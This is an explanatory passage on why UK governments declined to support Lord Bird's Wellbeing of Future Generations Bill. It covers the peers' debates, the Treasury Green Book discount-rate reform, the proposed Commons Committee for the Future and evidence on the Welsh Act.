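Some MPs are instead pursuing a parliamentary Committee for the Future, which resembles the joint committee in Bird's bill. The Commons Liaison Committee, then chaired by the Conservative MP Sir Bernard Jenkin, published the current proposal just before the 2024 election. The proposed committee would bring the interests of future generations into government planning and hold ministers and officials to account, according to Wired-Gov's *Government Response welcomed by former and current Liaison Committee chairs* (2025), a reprint of a parliamentary press release.

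According to the School of International Futures' *Politicians, Future Generations and protecting Democracy*, the same report called for a yearly assessment of long-term trends and for intergenerational impact assessments. Bird's bill had close equivalents of both.

The Labour government replied in April 2025. It accepted most of the report's recommendations but declined to create the committee, arguing that existing committees already scrutinised departments' strategies well enough, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Promoting national strategy* (2025). Jenkin was disappointed but predicted that the idea "will not go away".

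Supporters took it up again at a meeting in the Commons on 17 March 2026, organised by the School of International Futures and other civil society groups. Davies-Tyrie and colleagues describe a body that would scrutinise strategy across the whole of government and provide continuity across elections. More than twenty organisations back the plan, and one of the first steps they suggest is a new APPG to help build support.

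The UK Youth Climate Coalition, a group of young campaigners, also met MPs working on the plan that month and presented the results of a survey. In its report, *Giving Youth a Voice in Our Future* (2026), the coalition supports the committee but asks for young people to be involved from the start. Respondents' suggestions included youth advisory councils and scrutiny panels, and some wanted to go further, with a Future Generations Act and a commissioner. The coalition recruited respondents through its own networks and does not say how many took part, so the survey is a poor guide to what young people in general want.

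The proposed committee, as Jenkin describes it, would be a Commons select committee made up of MPs, whereas Bird wanted equal numbers of MPs and peers. Bird's committee would have scrutinised individual bills, while the new one would concentrate on the government's overall strategy.

Davies-Tyrie and colleagues thought the committee could exist "within the year", but the Commons does not appear to have set it up by early December 2026. MPs can create a select committee by passing a motion, so the proposal would not have to wait in the Friday queue for private members' bills. But MPs would need time to debate and vote on the motion, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable.

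## Why governments declined to support it

The bill ran out of time in the Commons before any debate, so the Conservative government never had to explain its position there. Its reasons are known mainly from Lord True, the Cabinet Office minister who spoke for the government in the Lords in March 2020 and June 2021. True had chaired the Lords committee on fairness between generations, and both times he praised Bird and shared his aims. He said in 2021 that the argument was "not so much about ends" as about mechanisms, and the government doubted that Bird's mechanisms would be "practicable and effective", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021).

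His first reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020), was vaguer. He thought the bill was too broad and had reservations about creating a new public body and new duties. He also took up points made by Lord Howarth, a Labour peer who admired the Welsh Act but asked who would hold such a powerful commissioner to account and worried about giving judges more to decide. By 2021 these points were central to the government's case.

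### The Green Book and the discount rate

True argued that the government already planned for the long term. His most specific example was the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of different options. Departments must follow it for any proposal involving significant public spending (HM Treasury, *The Green Book*, 2013, page last updated October 2026).

Lord Whitty, a Labour peer, thought the Green Book was part of the problem because of discounting, in which analysts reduce the value of a future benefit by a fixed percentage for each year until it arrives. At a discount rate r, a benefit B arriving in t years has a present value of B ÷ (1 + r)^t.

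Suppose a project will produce £100 of benefit in 50 years. At a discount rate of 8%, which Whitty said the Treasury had used for years, that benefit is worth £2.13 today. At 3.5%, the standard rate when True spoke, it is worth £17.91. If the project costs £10 now, the benefit outweighs the cost at 3.5% but not at 8%.

Whitty overstated the effect of discounting. He told peers that a discount rate of 3.5% would cut £1,000 of benefit in five years' time to £700, but the correct figure is about £842. In 2021 he quoted past rates as high as 15%, but those were Treasury bill rates, the interest on short-term government borrowing. He was right that discounting shrinks benefits to distant generations, though at 3.5% a benefit 20 years away keeps half its value.

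*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) sets out the three parts of the 3.5% rate. Half a percentage point reflected a preference for having things sooner, and one point allowed for catastrophic risk. The other two points came from expected economic growth, since an extra pound will matter less to people in future if they are richer. Whitty attacked this assumption in 2020, arguing that growth alone would not give later generations the means to deal with climate change and depleted resources.

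The Treasury has since accepted part of the complaint. Its 2025 review of the Green Book heard concerns that the discount rate "unfairly undermines" schemes with distant benefits, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review*. The Treasury then commissioned two academics, Freeman and Groom, to review the rate. They found that the assumption of 2% annual growth was out of date because it was based on average growth between 1949 and 1999, and recommended 1.5%. After other adjustments, they arrived at a standard rate of 3%, which consists of a 2% risk-free rate plus 1% for project risk.

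The Treasury announced in September 2026 that it would lower the social discount rate as part of plans to increase investment (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut to 3% in the Budget and committed the government to reviewing the rate every five years (University of York, 2026). The old rate had applied since 2003 (York Health Economics Consortium, *The Social Discount Rate Shift*).

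| Discount rate | Value today of £100 of benefit in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 8%, Whitty's figure for the past | £2.13 |
| 3.5%, the standard rate from 2003 | £17.91 |
| 3%, the standard rate now | £22.81 |
| 3% for 30 years, then 2.5%, as Freeman and Groom recommend | £25.14 |
| 1.5% for 30 years, then 1%, as they recommend for "social insurance" projects | £52.43 |

The first three rows use a single rate throughout, although the Green Book already used a lower rate after 30 years. For standard projects, Freeman and Groom recommend 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. Their "social insurance" category covers projects that bring the most benefit in a disaster, such as pandemic preparedness. They also want undiscounted benefits listed year by year for projects that affect several generations, so that people can debate fairness separately. This would serve part of the purpose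 of Bird's impact assessments.

The change supports both sides of the argument. By the standard the Treasury now uses, Whitty was right that the government's main tool gave too little weight to the distant future. The Treasury also took until 2026 to replace a growth figure based on data that ended in 1999, a delay an outside watchdog might have challenged. But it made the correction by changing its guidance, without an Act or a commissioner.

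Even with a better discount rate, the Green Book serves a different purpose from Bird's bill. It helps officials compare ways of reaching an objective, but it does not set the objective or require anyone to check later whether the department met it. The Welsh government uses the Green Book alongside its own Act.

### A new public body

True said the government's policy was to create new arm's-length bodies, which operate at some distance from ministers, only if there was a "clear and pressing requirement" and no viable alternative. He did not think the bill met that test. He also feared that a Commission could let departments "off the hook" by doing their long-term thinking for them.

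Labour's Lord Browne had expected a refusal and asked Lord True to name the alternative. Lord True cited the Green Book, a forthcoming white paper on levelling up and the commitments made at that month's G7 summit. None of these gave anyone outside a department the job of checking its long-term plans.

Lord Bourne, a Conservative who supported the bill, asked why the results were so poor if successive governments had always been committed to prevention and long-term planning, as two senior civil servants had told his select committee that week. He recalled a pandemic flu exercise in October 2016 that found the country had too few ventilators, and said the government took no action afterwards. His example was also a good answer to Lord Flight, another Conservative, who had argued that nobody forecast Covid and that the biggest events always come as a surprise.

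The worry that departments would avoid responsibility is harder to reconcile with the bill, which placed most of its duties on departments and other public bodies. In Wales, the commissioner seems to have pushed at least one organisation to do more of its own thinking. Lord Aberdare, a trustee of the National Library of Wales, said in 2020 that the library had been sceptical at first but, with "active encouragement, to put it mildly" from the commissioner, had matched each of its strategic objectives to the national goals. He found the process useful but described the outcomes so far as "relatively modest".

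Aberdare thought the commissioner was the most valuable part of Bird's bill. He wanted the bill to cover fewer organisations at first, scale back the assemblies and committees, and rely more on persuasion than on legal duties. These changes might have addressed True's complaint that the bill was too broad, but not his objection to a new public body.

### Elected politicians and appointed guardians

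True also objected to the Commission on constitutional grounds. Its members, with seven-year terms and enforcement powers, might "embed a particular view of the future". He thought people with different views should settle such questions in Parliament.

Lord Moylan, a Conservative, went further and called the bill "avowedly anti-democratic". He cited a passage in Bird's explanatory notes about why democracies neglect the future, which he took to mean that voters could not be trusted. He also argued that earlier generations had built sewers and railways without such a law. He said private investors had their own reason to think ahead, because a railway would repay its cost only if it ran for a very long time.

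Lord Lilley, another Conservative, disliked bills that try to bind future Parliaments and called them futile because no Parliament can bind its successors. He was right about the law, but that makes the bill less of a threat to democracy, since a later Parliament could have repealed it by an ordinary vote. Until then, it would mainly have restrained ministers.

Lilley made a stronger point when he applied the future generations principle himself. He agreed with it but thought recent governments had broken it by closing schools during the pandemic to protect older people. He also believed climate policy kept poor countries poor to benefit descendants who would be far richer. Many of the bill's supporters thought the same principle required much faster climate action. A Commission reviewing climate policy would have had to take a side, which was close to what True feared.

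The Liberal Democrat Lord Shipley replied to Moylan that the bill would aid democracy by "enabling us to understand better the impact of today's policy decisions". That fairly describes the forecasts and impact assessments but leaves out the enforcement powers. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, the former Lord Chief Justice, welcomed those powers because they would ensure that politicians "could not give way to short-term or electoral interests", which was much the same reason Moylan objected to the bill. In his reply to the debate, Bird joked about learning that he was anti-democratic.

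### Whether courts could enforce the duties

True told peers it was "hard to see how legal enforceability would work in practice". Thomas, who had studied the question as chair of the Commission on Justice in Wales, thought Bird's bill dealt with two possible weaknesses of the Welsh Act, the vagueness of its duties and the lack of a proper mechanism for enforcing them. He thought the bill's duties could be made specific enough, either in the law itself or through the Commission's recommendations, and that the High Court could enforce them.

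A Welsh case supports his criticism of the earlier Act. In 2019 Mrs Justice Lambert refused permission for a legal challenge to the closure of Cymer Afan Comprehensive, a school in Neath Port Talbot. Campaigners had relied partly on the Act, but she considered its duties too general and aspirational for a court to enforce through judicial review. A refusal of permission carries less weight as a precedent than a full judgment, but it shows that the Act may be of little help to someone trying to stop a particular decision.

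Bird's bill would have given judges more to rule on, though probably less than Thomas suggested, because public bodies could have declined recommendations and would have set their own objectives.

True thought the Commission too powerful and its duties too hard to enforce. These two legal worries are compatible if the duties are so vague that the Commission and the courts have to decide what they mean, since that would give unelected people more power.

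### Impact assessments and paperwork

True said that some critics of the Welsh Act saw it as a "blunt tool" that forced long-term thinking into a prescribed process. He also quoted its supporters, who considered it ground-breaking, and did not say which side was right.

Lord Walney, an independent peer and Simon Fell's predecessor as MP, had a similar worry about Bird's impact assessments. He supported the bill and admitted he had been wrong to dismiss wellbeing as a policy aim. But he thought impact assessments often failed to improve decisions, even with well-defined data, and could just add to the work of overstretched public bodies. He expected the risk to be greater with something as contested as future wellbeing.

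Baroness Watkins, a crossbencher, wanted to simplify the bill and feared slow, repetitive rounds of consultation, but she considered the impact assessments essential. Shipley said existing equality and environmental assessments "make a difference". Labour's Lord Blunkett thought ministers should at least pause before each measure and consider how it would look in 20 years.

None of these peers offered evidence on whether assessments change decisions. Walney's concern is partly justified because the bill covered even trivial proposals. Requiring assessments only for proposals above a minimum size would have reduced the paperwork.

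### What the Welsh Act had changed

Supporters of the bill relied heavily on the Welsh example. Lord Wigley passed on claims from Delyth Jewell, a member of the Welsh parliament. She said the Act had led the Welsh government to declare a climate emergency in 2019, made it think harder before spending money on roads, and given the public a way to challenge short-term decisions. Baroness Finlay, a crossbencher who works in Wales, had earlier cited the country's minimum price for alcohol as an example of protecting future generations.

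The climate and alcohol examples are weak evidence for the Act, because Westminster and Scotland took similar steps without such an Act. The House of Commons declared a climate emergency within days of the Welsh government, and Scotland, as Finlay mentioned, also adopted a minimum alcohol price.

The evidence on roads is better. In June 2019 Mark Drakeford, then first minister of Wales, cancelled a planned M4 relief road around Newport. Sophie Howe had used her public platform as commissioner to oppose it. But Drakeford's reasons were the cost and environmental damage, and a planning inspector had recommended building the road while the Act was in force. The Act may have strengthened the case against the road, but it did not require Drakeford to cancel it, and the cost might have been enough on its own. Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, also credited the Act with a 2021 Welsh moratorium on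 new road-building, but gave no evidence for this.

Even the Act's admirers described its effects as limited. Labour's Baroness Andrews said in 2020 that it had given public bodies permission to "unsettle the status quo" but not really the power to do so. The commissioner wanted more powers. Finlay called the Act a checklist that had created "an undercurrent of different thinking", which may be true but is difficult to measure. Baroness Wilcox, a former leader of Newport council, described a successful first year for the city's wellbeing plan without giving any results.

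True had promised in 2020 to examine the Welsh model. Fifteen months later Labour's Lord Watson asked whether the government had done so. True replied that peers would no doubt examine it in committee, but the Lords skipped that stage. He offered no evidence in either of his speeches that the Act had slowed Welsh government down or wasted money.

### Labour in government

Labour, which took office in July 2024, has given a less definite answer. In April 2025 Ellie Reeves replied for the Cabinet Office to a written question about long-term planning and fairness between generations. She said there had been "no specific assessment" of a UK-wide commissioner (Parallel Parliament, *Departmental Responsibilities*, 2025). Most of her reply listed measures for children already alive, including more childcare, £1.4 billion for rebuilding schools and a taskforce on child poverty.

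Reeves's answer shows that nine months after Labour took office, the department responsible had not studied the idea of a commissioner. She did not reject the idea, so her answer is not evidence that she agreed with True's objections. Nor did it break Labour's 2019 manifesto promise, which was for a narrower law on health and wellbeing. The government came closer to True's thinking that month when it turned down a Committee for the Future on the grounds that existing committees were enough.

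After the change of prime minister in summer 2026, the new government completed the discount rate reform that Keir Starmer's government had begun. The reform gives future benefits more weight in official calculations but places no new legal duty on ministers. It is the sort of change to existing tools that True had preferred.

### Reasons ministers did not give

Two peers who welcomed the bill, Lord Bates and Baroness Garden, raised the issue of cost, but it was not among True's main objections. Ministers may have worried about the cost to departments, for which Bird had no estimate, though True did not say so.

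Ministers may also have wanted to avoid giving campaigners a new way to sue them. True's doubts about the courts fit this explanation, but he presented them as practical concerns. Andrews blamed a "Victorian Treasury" interested only in costs and benefits. Bird expected some departments to find the idea difficult but did not name the Treasury or any other department as an opponent.

Labour's Lord Brooke predicted in June 2021 that Lord True would use "all the lovely words of comfort" but reject the bill, and that the Commons would never find time for it. He was right about the outcome, but that does not show why the government declined to support the bill.

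Bird's own account of his lobbying suggests a simpler political difficulty, which is that the bill would not help constituents already in trouble. He told peers about meeting an MP from the north of England, first elected in 2019, who asked what the bill would do for a constituent who came to her in desperate trouble. When Bird said it would do nothing, she asked why she should vote for it. He replied by asking what would have happened if her predecessors had dealt with the problem before it reached her.
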